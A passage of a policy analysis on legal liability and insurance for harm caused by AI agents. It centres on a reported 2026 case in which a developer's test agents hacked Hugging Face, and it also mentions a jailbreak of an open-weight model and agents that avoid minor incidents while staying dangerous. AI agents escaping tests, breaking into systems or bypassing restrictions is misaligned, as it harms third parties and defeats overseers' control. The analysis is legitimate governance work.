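The act would also void any promise by a customer, such as a small software company, to reimburse the developer for claims. It would override contract terms that limit liability or send disputes to arbitration. Courts may strike down the arbitration rule, because federal law generally prevents states from banning arbitration for particular kinds of claims. That would affect only victims who had signed a contract with the developer, so others, such as Hugging Face, could still go to court.

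Victims would have six years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the injury. The state attorney general could also seek penalties of up to $5 million per violation, but the cap would not apply if the model disrupted critical infrastructure.

### The CLAIM and SAFE AI drafts

Representative Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It would hold developers responsible for harm that AI agents cause, even if the developers took reasonable care, Stanciuc reports.

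Of the US proposals, this one seems to fit the Hugging Face breach best, because the agents belonged to the developer and the victim was a third party, the group Wu expects the draft to help. Hugging Face would not have to find out what OpenAI's staff knew in May and early July. It would still have to prove that the agents caused its loss, and the outcome would depend on whether the final definition of harm included the cost of investigating a break-in. If the definition covered only injuries and physical damage, Hugging Face would gain very little.

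Hashim and colleagues reported that the liability title of the SAFE AI Act draft covers a model's unintended actions against third parties. OpenAI called the actions in July unintended in its own report, which Hugging Face could quote on this point.

Other cases would be less clear. OpenAI wanted its models to hack, but only inside the test. Suppose a customer tells an agent to collect information about a competitor, and the agent breaks into the competitor's email. The developer may argue that the agent was doing what the customer wanted. The victim would reply that neither the developer nor the customer had asked for a crime. To make such cases manageable, Congress would need to specify whose intention matters and how a court should establish it, perhaps from the developer's published rules for the model's behaviour.

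The word "unintended" also suggests that the title would not cover deliberate misuse, such as a thief telling a model to empty somebody's account. The thief's victims would have to rely on other law. This limit is sensible because it focuses liability on the accidents that developers can do most to prevent. It would also avoid Ramakrishnan's objection that a developer might have to pay because its model taught programming well.

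### The European route

The European Union has revised its Product Liability Directive to cover software, including AI systems. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market or enter service after that date. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which left unclear whether software was a product. A substantially updated product can count as new, so models that developers keep changing may soon come under the new rules.

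The claimant does not have to prove that the maker was careless, but must show that the product was defective. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts consider its foreseeable uses, how its maker presents it, its ability to keep learning, and any cybersecurity requirements. Showing that the design is unusual or that someone was hurt is therefore not enough to prove a defect.

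Suppose a woman in Lyon buys an AI assistant after the rules take effect, and it deletes her family photographs when she asks it to sort them. She may not know whether the deletion was caused by an error in the model or interference from another program. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant records, while protecting trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective.

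The court must also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned during ordinary use. If the product was defective and the damage is the kind that such a defect typically causes, the court must presume that the defect caused it. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the woman may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

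In most member states, the developer can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence could matter a great deal for AI models, whose behaviour often surprises their makers. It would be harder to use if the danger was already known, such as an agent's tendency to bypass restrictions to finish a task.

Hugging Face would have no claim under this directive because only individuals can claim. The directive also excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. It covers private data that is destroyed or corrupted, so a user whose files the agents had only copied would have no claim for damaged data either. The breach also happened before the new rules applied, and OpenAI had never put the research model on the market.

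The withdrawn AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have been more useful to companies because it covered all kinds of victims and damage under national fault-based law. A court could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. It could also have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's output if the claimant proved that the defendant broke a duty of care, that this probably influenced the output, and that the output caused the damage. The defendant could have challenged the presumption.

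The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European company that suffered a breach like Hugging Face's would therefore normally have to sue under a member state's negligence rules, without the proposal's help.

### How the laws compare

The table shows how each law would apply to the $2 million claim, assuming that Congress passes the AI LEAD Act and the drafts and makes them cover the July breach.

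| Law | Can Hugging Face sue? | Does its loss count? | What must it prove besides causation? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US negligence law | Yes | Perhaps not, if it is purely financial | Carelessness | Good evidence of carelessness, but the claim may fail over the type of loss |
| AI LEAD Act | Doubtful | Yes | Carelessness, or a defect at the time of sale or distribution | Probably fails |
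| ARCH Act | Yes, after a catastrophe | No, the harm is too small | That a frontier model caused a catastrophe | Fails |
| CLAIM Act draft | Probably, as a third party | Depends on the final definition of harm | That the developer is responsible for the agent, but not carelessness | Succeeds if the loss counts |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Probably, as a third party | Depends on the final definition of harm | That the action was unintended | Succeeds if the loss counts |
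| EU Product Liability Directive | No | No | A defect | Fails |

The three laws that most clearly provide for strict liability as written (the ARCH Act, the AI LEAD Act's strict claim and the EU directive) would all probably leave Hugging Face without compensation. It might do better with an ordinary negligence claim. For this kind of accident, a legislature would do more for victims by covering financial loss and unreleased models than by only removing the need to prove fault.

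### Why causation stays hard without fault

On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that an AI system had attacked it but not whose system it was. It learned that the system was OpenAI's because OpenAI investigated and came forward. Other victims may not find out whose system harmed them, and a claimant can't sue an unknown developer for long under any liability rule. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a public store of software packages, to the EU's AI Office, perhaps partly because the scope of the reporting duty is unclear.

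Liability may make such silence more common because, as Ramakrishnan warns, the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. Strict liability could make the problem worse where a victim only has to prove which model was involved. A duty to report incidents, with heavy penalties for concealment, would give companies a reason to come forward that liability alone does not.

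Even if the victim knows which model was involved, it may be unclear whether the harm would have happened without it. Suppose a city has 1,000 cases of online fraud a year, and the number rises to 1,600 after criminals start to use a new model. The model is responsible for 600 cases, but nobody can tell which ones. For any one victim, the chance that the model caused the fraud is 600 out of 1,600, or 37.5 percent. Civil courts usually require more than 50 percent, so all the victims would lose if these statistics were their only evidence.

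If the number rose to 2,500 instead, the chance would be 60 percent. Every victim could then win, and the developer would pay for 2,500 frauds although it had caused only 1,500. Strict liability doesn't correct either result, because the problem doesn't depend on how careful the developer was. The problem also weakens Shavell's argument, which assumes that injurers pay for the harm they cause. A court could make the developer pay 37.5 percent of each loss in the first case and 60 percent in the second, but US courts seldom divide damages in this way.

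Several developers may also have contributed to the harm. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, considers whether existing doctrines such as market-share liability could help. California's highest court adopted this rule in 1980 for women whose mothers had taken a harmful drug during pregnancy. The women could not identify the manufacturer, so each company had to pay according to its share of the market. That was reasonable because the companies had sold the same drug. But AI models differ in their abilities and safeguards, so a developer with half the market might have caused almost none of the break-ins. Market shares would therefore be a poor guide to each developer's responsibility unless courts could adjust them for how dangerous each model was.

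Human decisions can further complicate the chain of causation. If a criminal buys passwords that an AI agent stole and uses them to rob a bank, the bank must show that the robbery was a close enough consequence of the agent's theft. The developer will blame the criminal, and perhaps the bank's weak security. A rule barring developers from arguing that a model acted autonomously would not settle this dispute, because the developer would be blaming what people did after the model acted.

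Better records would solve some of these problems. A legislature could require developers to keep logs of what their agents do outside the company, and let courts presume causation if the logs are missing and the victim shows that the developer's model was probably involved. The developer could rebut the presumption with other evidence. This rule would work well for agents on the developer's own computers, but it would not help much with copies that other people run.

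The ARCH Act contains no presumption of causation. A family that relied on its 12-month threshold might have to prove that a developer's models had caused 99 other deaths as well as their relative's, and strangers could hold the evidence about those other deaths.

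## Whether individual researchers, universities and open-weight developers would be liable

Victims who trace harm to a model must decide whom to sue. The company is the obvious choice, but engineers trained the model, executives approved its release, and a university may have supplied a dataset. If the weights are public, someone outside the company may have removed the safeguards.

### Employees

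Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for harm that its employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist while making a delivery, the cyclist can sue the delivery company even if its managers did nothing wrong. The company usually isn't liable if the driver was using the van for a weekend trip. Vicarious liability is strict for the employer, but the victim still has to show that an employee did something wrong.

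The cyclist could also sue the driver, but the company normally has more money and better insurance. An engineer who carelessly connects a test to the internet could be sued personally in the same way. California law requires employers to reimburse employees for losses they necessarily incur in doing their jobs, so an engineer there who lost such a case could often recover the money from the company.

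Vicarious liability doesn't cover AI agents, because the law does not treat them as employees. Paul Ohm told the Senate hearing that the reports on last summer's incidents would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). If OpenAI's staff had broken into Hugging Face to finish a work task, the company would probably be liable in a civil claim. Because agents did it, Hugging Face has to show that the people who built or supervised the agents were careless.

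Holding individuals liable may be difficult when many people each made a small contribution. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language news article, reports that about 1,200 AI agents were involved in the breach. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a "many hands" problem, in which an organisation causes harm but no individual is clearly responsible. Strict liability for the company avoids this problem without making any engineer pay.

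The ARCH Act, the model bill on catastrophes, does not mention employees. The Future of Life Institute defines a frontier developer as a "person" that conducted or directed a training run above the threshold and "develops, maintains, or controls" a frontier model. In US statutes, "person" normally includes individuals, so a victim could argue that the engineer in charge of the run qualifies. A court would probably reject this argument because the bill's findings describe its targets as "commercially benefiting actors", but a sentence exempting ordinary employees would remove the doubt.

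### Executives and directors

To hold a director personally liable for harm the company caused, the victim normally has to show that the director took part in the wrong, for example by ordering staff to skip a safety test.

Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to supervise it, as they did after the Fukushima nuclear accident. In 2019 Delaware's highest court let such a case proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Any damages in such cases go to the company, so they help victims only indirectly.

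The ARCH Act would go further by defining a developer to include anyone who controls the company through "day-to-day managerial authority" over the development, training, evaluation or release of models. The definition excludes board members without that authority and passive investors. A chief executive who decides when to release models therefore appears to be covered, and could owe the full cost of a catastrophe under joint and several liability.

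There is good reason to hold executives responsible, because they choose the risk and often hold shares that rise in value if it succeeds. But under this rule, a chief executive who delayed a release for six months of testing would owe as much as one who cancelled the tests. Strict liability for the company already gives it a reason to consider the risk that remains after testing. Recklessness would be a fairer standard for individuals because it would distinguish between these two executives.

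### Universities

The ARCH Act exempts accredited institutions of higher education, but a university apparently loses the exemption if it is itself a developer of the model that caused the harm, so a university that trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations would be in the same position as a company. Because the act imposes liability only on frontier developers, a university that only supplied a dataset or used somebody else's model would not be liable even without the exemption.

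Few universities could afford a training run that large, so in practice the act would apply to hardly any of them. But small projects can be dangerous too. For example, a virology laboratory might fine-tune an open-weight model on unpublished data about which mutations help a virus spread. The work might take 10^21 operations, a hundred-thousandth of the threshold, and still make the model far more useful to someone planning an attack. Neither the laboratory nor a start-up that did the same work would be liable under the ARCH Act.

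Victims could still sue the laboratory for negligence, but if it belonged to a state university, the state's immunity from lawsuits or a cap on damages might limit what they could recover.

The EU AI Act has two research exemptions, which both universities and companies can use. The first covers AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. The second covers research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service, but not testing in real-world conditions. Since the Act regulates conduct and doesn't provide compensation, neither exemption prevents a victim from suing under national law.

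The first exemption saves a lot of unnecessary paperwork for someone like a doctoral student who trains a small model to classify galaxies. The second is harder to justify by risk, because a model that can hack is equally dangerous whether its developer is writing a journal article or preparing a product. OpenAI's research model had not been released when it broke into Hugging Face, and the company could argue that the exemption covered the test. An exemption based on the model's capabilities and how well the developer isolates it would match the risk better.

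Ohm's proposals could affect universities more than the ARCH Act would. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm recommended strict liability for both developers and deployers of AI when serious physical injury or death is connected with an AI cyber incident. A university hospital could then be liable for an agent it had bought and could not retrain. The ARCH Act protects such deployers because they have limited ability to test or fix the underlying model.

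### Open-weight developers

A company that publishes a model's weights can't control what other people do with them. The ARCH Act would make a frontier developer strictly liable for any "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophe that a published model, or a model derived from it, causes within five years of release.

Suppose a company publishes a model in March 2027. In 2030 a criminal group removes the safeguards and uses the model to shut down a state's water supply. The company would have to pay if it could reasonably have foreseen such an attack. A platform that distributed the model on substantially the same terms as the company would be exempt. The criminals would probably not count as frontier developers, so victims would have to pursue them under other laws.

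The requirement of foreseeability would give the company little protection. Users can remove an open-weight model's safety restrictions. 葉 reports that the British security firm Mindgard bypassed the restrictions on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and that the model then produced dangerous information about terrorist plots, cyberattacks, assassinations and biological weapons. After such results, a developer can't easily claim that misuse was unforeseeable.

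The act is less clear about liability after five years. Its general rule of strict liability has no time limit and also covers developers that release weights. A victim of an attack in 2033 could rely on the general rule, while the company would argue that the specific rule for open-weight models replaces it. A five-year limit makes some sense for cyberattacks, because defenders will have better tools by then, but less for biological weapons, because instructions for making a pathogen will still be dangerous.

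Critics object that liability on this scale would end the open release of frontier models. A company that runs a model on its own computers can block suspicious users, correct faults and charge every customer a little for the risk. A company that gives the weights away can do none of this. If it expects a 0.1 percent chance each year of a $5 billion catastrophe, its expected liability over five years is $25 million. If publication brings in only $10 million of business, the company will keep the weights private, even if hospitals, researchers and small firms would have gained $200 million from using them. (These figures are invented.)

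More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that these models strengthen defence and increase transparency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suspects that open-weight models are more likely to do the opposite, 葉 reports. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in the debate.

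Supporters of liability can reply that an open-weight developer cannot undo the publication of a model's weights. The developer has full control only before publication, so that is when it most needs a reason to consider the possible harm.

This reply is persuasive for a model with new and dangerous abilities, but much less so if equally capable weights are already public. An attacker could have used those instead, and the victim might be unable to show that the new release made a difference. Foreign models also weaken the rule. The ARCH Act would apply to Moonshot if one of its models hurt people in a state that had adopted the act, but the victims might never collect damages from a company in China. American companies might stop publishing weights while Americans continued to download Chinese models. A legislature could reduce this problem by limiting the publisher's liability to dangers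 that its release significantly increased.

The EU's new product liability rules exclude free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a small model would therefore not be liable under those rules, but a company that publishes weights to attract paying customers might not qualify for the exclusion.

### Criminal liability

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking.

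The existing law's intent requirement hinders prosecutors as well as victims, because the government must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who formerly headed a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not turn to this law as it stands. Elimu Kajunju, an AI governance lawyer, disagreed and argued that after several such incidents, a company can no longer say it didn't know what its agents could do.

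Kajunju's argument is better evidence of recklessness than of knowledge. Someone who speeds past a school every morning knows they might hit a child one day, but that is different from knowing they are about to hit one. The bill would help prosecutors who can prove only recklessness.

According to 葉, an operator would be liable for knowing that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. For a developer, the prosecution would have to prove two things:

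- The developer failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place.
- It knew, or should have known, that the agent was capable of hacking.

This is much closer to negligence than to strict liability, because a developer with reasonable safeguards would not be guilty even if its agent caused enormous damage. But "should have known" is a low standard for a crime, since a developer could be guilty without realising there was any danger. Roll Call reported that Hawley had earlier spoken of holding companies liable for "reckless" design. Recklessness is harder to prove, because it normally means that the defendant knew of a serious risk and ignored it.

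The July test shows how the developer's standard might work. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability, so it knew they could hack, and a case would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. Hawley called the test "reckless" in a letter, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. But OpenAI could not be convicted under the new law, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

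Murphy wants the bill to reach individuals, and said that executives might go to prison. How far it reaches below them depends on its definition of "developer". A junior engineer should not become a criminal because a colleague left out a safeguard. Operators are a simpler case, since an operator may be one person running an agent at home. By contrast, Senator Hawley's GUARD Act, a bill on chatbots and children, aims its criminal penalties at companies, according to his office's *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).

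Some crimes may have no guilty human. Krook imagines a user who gives an AI agent a lawful goal, which the agent pursues by hiring people online for small jobs that together amount to a crime. The user didn't ask for a crime and the workers don't know about it, so nobody has criminal intent. Krook proposes strict liability offences for developers in cases of public harm and systemic risk.

US law already has a few strict liability offences. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, after inspectors found rats in a food warehouse. Prosecutors did not have to prove that Park meant to break the law, only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to do so. But he was fined only $250. Years in prison would be much harder to justify for somebody who had taken every reasonable precaution, so strict offences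 for AI would be better limited to company fines.

### Putting a price on pathogen research

Virologists have had a similar debate about experiments that make dangerous viruses spread more easily. The research may help the world prepare for a pandemic, but an accident could start one, and no scientist or university could pay for the damage.

In *Beyond Risk-Benefit Analysis* (2016), Owen Cotton-Barratt, Sebastian Farquhar and Andrew Snyder-Beattie proposed charging each research project for the risk it imposes on the public. The charge could be based on an independent risk assessment or on the price of compulsory liability insurance, in which case insurers would have to estimate the risk. The funder would then decide whether the science was worth its full cost, including the charge. Nobody would have to quantify the scientific benefits, which are even harder to estimate than the risks.

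Suppose an experiment costs $2 million and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a pandemic that would do $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million, so the total expected cost is $12 million. A safer method costs $3 million and has a 1 in 10 million chance of the same disaster, which adds $100,000 in expected damage, for a total of $3.1 million. A funder that ignored the risk would choose the first method, while one that had to pay for the risk would probably choose the second. The scientist would not have to pay personally in either case.

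Adding the price of an experiment's risk to its budget would suit university AI research well, because universities already submit budgets to outside funders. AI companies largely fund their own research, so a government would have to charge them a fee or make them buy insurance before a dangerous experiment. The price would be very uncertain. Biologists have records of laboratory infections, but AI developers have little comparable experience of models escaping. One expert might price a test at $100,000 and another at $10 million, and insurers would not want to cover the largest disasters. A rough price could still be useful for comparing two versions of the same experiment, since many errors in the estimate would affect both.

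### How researchers might respond

Personal liability would make some researchers more careful, but it could easily make them too careful. An engineer who stops a useful experiment loses little, while one who allows it might lose a house if it causes harm. If the employer promises to pay any damages, the engineer no longer has that fear but also has less reason to take extra care. Personal civil liability is therefore a poor way to influence ordinary staff, whatever its merits for executives.

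Liability could also discourage people from admitting mistakes. An engineer who noticed an early warning sign, such as the agents' misuse of OpenAI's internal software in May, might hesitate to write it down, because the note would later prove that they knew. Aviation has long tried to avoid this problem by letting staff report errors without punishment. According to 葉, Ohm has pointed out that current law does not require AI companies to report that someone has hacked or hijacked their frontier models, so regulators may depend heavily on staff who are willing to speak.

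Some researchers might move abroad, but this would not necessarily protect their employers from liability. The ARCH Act applies wherever the developer is based if the harm affects a state's residents or people can use the model in that state. A company that wants American customers therefore could not escape liability by moving its laboratory to Singapore. An individual engineer in Singapore would be harder to sue, so rules aimed at individuals are more likely to drive people abroad than rules aimed at companies.

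Liability probably poses the greatest danger to safety research, because researchers who test for dangerous abilities have to bring those abilities out. The July breach happened during such a test. Fewer people would run these tests if Congress punished testers more readily than people who never looked for a problem. The "should have known" standard in the Hawley-Murphy bill partly prevents this, because a developer could not protect itself by remaining ignorant.

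Outside evaluators need protection too, especially if Congress gives them the same access as a company's own employees. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, has recommended that it do so. Bailey helped develop the policies that discouraged the Justice Department from prosecuting security researchers who look for flaws in good faith. A similar rule could cover AI researchers who isolate their tests and promptly report any escape. Prosecutors could still charge someone who saw a model escaping and kept the test running.

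## Harm larger than the developer can pay for

A victim can sue the right developer and win, and still receive only part of the damages. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it can't pay everything a court could award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will be no more careful than if they could cause only $30,000 of harm, because they can't lose more than they have.

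Strict liability gives even a large company too little incentive to avoid harm if the possible harm is much larger than the company can pay for. In an invented example, a developer worth $50 billion plans to release a model with a 0.1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can't pay more than $50 billion, so its expected payment is only $50 million. Liability therefore gives it 5 percent of the incentive it should have. If it expects to earn $300 million from the release, it will go ahead. Joint and several liability wouldn't help much, because even five companies of this size could pay for only a quarter of the harm between them.

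Shavell shows that such a company will also take too little care, and that this problem is worse under strict liability than under negligence. Suppose $40 million of testing would halve the risk and so prevent $500 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, testing would reduce the company's expected payment from $50 million to $25 million, so the company would save money by skipping it. Under negligence, a company that tests properly owes nothing, so testing would save it the whole $50 million and be worth doing. If testing cost $200 million, the company would skip it under either rule. Strict liability still discourages the release itself slightly more, but for the largest disasters its advantage is smaller than Shavell's earlier argument about activity suggests.

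Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that this simple model ignores future profits and everything else a company's leaders care about besides money. On the other hand, much of an AI start-up's value lies in its software, its brand and its staff, who can leave, so a developer worth $50 billion the day before a disaster might be able to pay far less a week later.

### Punitive damages for near misses

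In *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay in the magazine Noema, Weil imagines an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the developer, so it would have no financial reason to care whether the system might kill even more. Weil would have courts make the developer pay earlier, when a smaller accident reveals the same danger, by adding punitive damages to the victim's compensation. Courts normally use punitive damages to punish outrageous conduct, but in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes using them to charge developers for the risk of harm too large for anyone to pay for afterward.

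Suppose one of the developer's agents escapes from a test and does $2 million of damage, and a similar escape could cause the trillion-dollar disaster. Ordinary liability leaves $950 million of the expected harm unpaid, so punitive damages must cover that amount on average. The size of the award therefore depends on how likely the smaller accident was.

| Chance of the smaller accident | Award needed | Share of the company's value |
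|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | $4.75 billion | 9.5 percent |
| 5 percent | $19 billion | 38 percent |
| 2 percent | $47.5 billion | 95 percent |
| 1 percent | $95 billion | 190 percent |

If the chance is below 1.9 percent, the company can't pay the award, and the original problem returns. So the remedy works only if warning accidents are fairly common. Weil accepts this, and doubts that any politically realistic policy would do much about disasters that come without such accidents. The break-ins of 2026 suggest that a loss of control over agents causes smaller accidents first. A biological weapon might cause an epidemic without any smaller accident before it.

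The court also has to estimate the larger risk. If it puts the chance of the disaster at 0.01 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the award in the first row falls from $4.75 billion to $475 million. Experts' estimates of the chance differ by more than a factor of ten. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects courts' estimates to be inconsistent and suspects that companies might find good lawyers a safer investment than better safeguards.

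A company might also prevent the warning accidents without making the disaster less likely. For example, it could train its agents not to break into other companies during routine tests, but leave them just as likely to do so when the stakes were higher. It would then avoid the punitive damages without reducing the trillion-dollar risk. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges the problem and proposes to tie the award to how closely the two risks are connected. The company would pay a lot if the precautions that could have prevented the small accident would also have made the disaster less likely, and little or nothing otherwise. This is the right principle, but the court would also have to estimate how closely the risks are connected.

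US law would have to change too. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. For $2 million of damage, that would usually limit them to less than $20 million, far below $4.75 billion. Trout argues that Weil's awards might violate the constitutional right to due process. A legislature could authorise the awards by statute, but that would not remove the constitutional objection.

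### Why insurance would have to be compulsory

Insurance could make more money available to victims, but the companies that need it most have little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that the victim would otherwise bear. Partly for this reason, most US states require drivers to have liability insurance.

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) considers somebody who has $100,000 and a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person's expected liability is $1,000. A policy that covers $500,000 costs $5,000 at a fair price, so the person has to consider much more of the harm when deciding whether to go ahead. If the insurer can see what precautions the person takes, it can lower the premium to reward them. Reducing the chance of an accident by 0.1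 percentage points then saves the person $500, compared with $100 without the policy.

Compulsory insurance can make accidents more likely if the insurer can't see what precautions the customer takes. The insurer pays for the harm, and the customer pays the same premium however careless they are. In Shavell's 1986 model, people with compulsory full cover then take no care. An insurer can easily check whether a power station has installed a safety valve, but it may not know how well the station trains its operators. At an AI company, it could test a model and inspect the security around its weights, but it might not find out that managers ignore warnings from their staff.

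The law could instead require a company to hold a minimum amount of its own money. This would avoid the insurer's problem, but it would exclude companies that could pay for the expected harm but not the worst case. A start-up with a useful and fairly safe model might have to close because it didn't have $2 billion.

Compulsory insurance would help most with small developers and medium-sized disasters. Without insurance, a start-up worth $100 million whose model has a 0.1 percent chance of causing $2 billion of harm has 5 percent of the proper incentive. If it has to buy cover for the other $1.9 billion at a fair price, it pays for all the expected harm. Insurance would make little difference for the developer in the main example. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Adding that to the developer's own $50 billion would raise its incentive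 from 5 percent to only 7 percent.

### What insurers cover now

Most insurance for AI accidents exists because insurers did not think about AI when they wrote the policy. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) calls this "silent coverage". Suppose an accountant's AI agent sends a client's money to the wrong person. If the accountant's professional liability policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer may have to pay, because courts usually interpret unclear wording in the policyholder's favour.

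Insurers have started to explicitly exclude AI from coverage. Trout's 2025 article cites generative AI exclusions that Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, prepared for general liability insurance. Meanwhile, Munich Re, Chubb and start-ups such as Armilla have begun to sell policies for AI risks, but only for small and medium-sized accidents.

Catastrophes are mostly uninsured. According to Trout, existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit the payment for each claim. If a policy has a $5 million limit per claim and one data breach leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays at most $5 million for all 50. If an AI agent cut off a city's electricity, the developer would therefore probably have very little relevant insurance.

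Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because a fault in one AI model could lead to thousands of claims on the same day. Trout and colleagues report that three companies provide the models for more than 80 percent of AI deployments. House fires are easier to insure because a fire in Ohio doesn't make one in Texas more likely, so an insurer can cover both and expect few claims at once. Trout and colleagues support AI insurance, but they advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures at the companies that supply the models, at least for now. They believe that cover with limits in the billions is possible by 2030 if insurers share incident data and agree on standards. Many of them work for insurers and brokers that would sell this cover, so their forecast may be optimistic.

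### When insurers make an activity safer

Insurers have sometimes acted like regulators. US car insurers paid for crash tests and lobbied the government to make airbags compulsory. Trout cites a study in which drivers became 30 percent safer after letting their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. Insurance against rare and severe pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, also seems to have reduced accidents.

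Insurance has a worse record with other risks. Coverage for frequent, minor pollution appears to have made some companies less careful, and some insurers that cover cyberattacks have hired lawyers who helped customers hide damaging information. An insurer can reduce its payments by preventing harm or by making fault harder to prove, which may be cheaper. Strict liability would make the second option much less useful.

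Trout finds that insurers try hardest to prevent losses when they have a few large customers, cover very large losses and specialise in one industry. Mutual insurers, which belong to their customers, have the best record of preventing losses. Frontier AI fits some of these conditions well, because a handful of rich companies do most of the work. Trout also thinks insurance could correct problems other than a lack of money. AI companies are racing each other, often have overconfident founders, and underinvest in safety research that competitors could copy. Trout considers these problems more important than developers being unable to pay damages, because Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all pay $20 billion, though many start-ups could not.

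That conclusion depends on the $20 billion figure. Trout chose this amount because insurers could cover it, but a catastrophe could cause more harm than that. For $1 trillion of harm, a shortage of money matters a great deal even at the largest companies.

Pricing is a harder problem, because there is no record of AI catastrophes. Insurers have coped fairly well with dangers they had thought about, such as the effect of a pandemic on life insurance, but they did not foresee the September 11 attacks or that lockdowns would close thousands of insured businesses at once. AI is also changing quickly. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months, so insurers may learn little about this year's models from last year's claims. They could test the models themselves, but they would face the same shortage of specialists as an AI authority.

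Trout would require only the few leading developers to buy insurance, and only against named catastrophes. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover. The policy could not exclude biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure, and a company could not use an insurer it owned. A broader requirement, with limits of around $100 million and many permitted exclusions, would mostly cover everyday mistakes, which companies already have good commercial reasons to prevent.

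Insurers might refuse to sell such large policies. The insurers Trout spoke to would charge about 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and Trout expects the market to fail well before $2 billion. Even at 10 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost a developer $200 million a year. Trout proposes that the government encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make insurers provide the cover jointly if the developers don't.

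A mutual insurer would have access to the developers' own engineers, who know the technology best. But its members would inspect one another, and they might all prefer a lenient standard. They would also have little reason to prevent harm beyond the amount they had insured. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, says that compulsory insurance can't fully replace regulation. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although the company did not fund the article. Weil's more recent proposals also include compulsory insurance. Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a talk by Weil describes requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for the risks that remain uninsurable.

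### The government as last-resort insurer

Governments often step in when private insurers won't. After the September 11 attacks, insurers stopped offering affordable cover against terrorism, which held up construction projects and grounded aircraft. The US government then agreed to share future losses. It has a similar arrangement for nuclear accidents. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it caused a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew.

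A government guarantee can weaken the incentive to be careful. If the state promised to pay for all harm above $10 billion, the expected payment of the developer in the main example would fall from $50 million to $10 million, which is 1 percent of the expected harm. But refusing to give a guarantee doesn't solve the problem. Trout argues that no government can credibly say it will abandon disaster victims or let a critical industry collapse, so companies may already expect help that they don't pay for.

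Trout proposed in 2024 that developers pay for the guarantee. Before each large training run, a developer would pay a fee based on the expected harm, as in the proposal for pathogen research. If the best estimate was a 0.1 percent chance of $1 trillion of harm, the fee would be $1 billion, which would restore the full incentive even though the company is worth only $50 billion. The fee would have to reflect the developer's own precautions. The fees for nuclear plants depended only on their maximum power output, so operators could not reduce them by running a plant more safely. The US tax that pays for oil spills has the same weakness, because it is a fixed amount per barrel.

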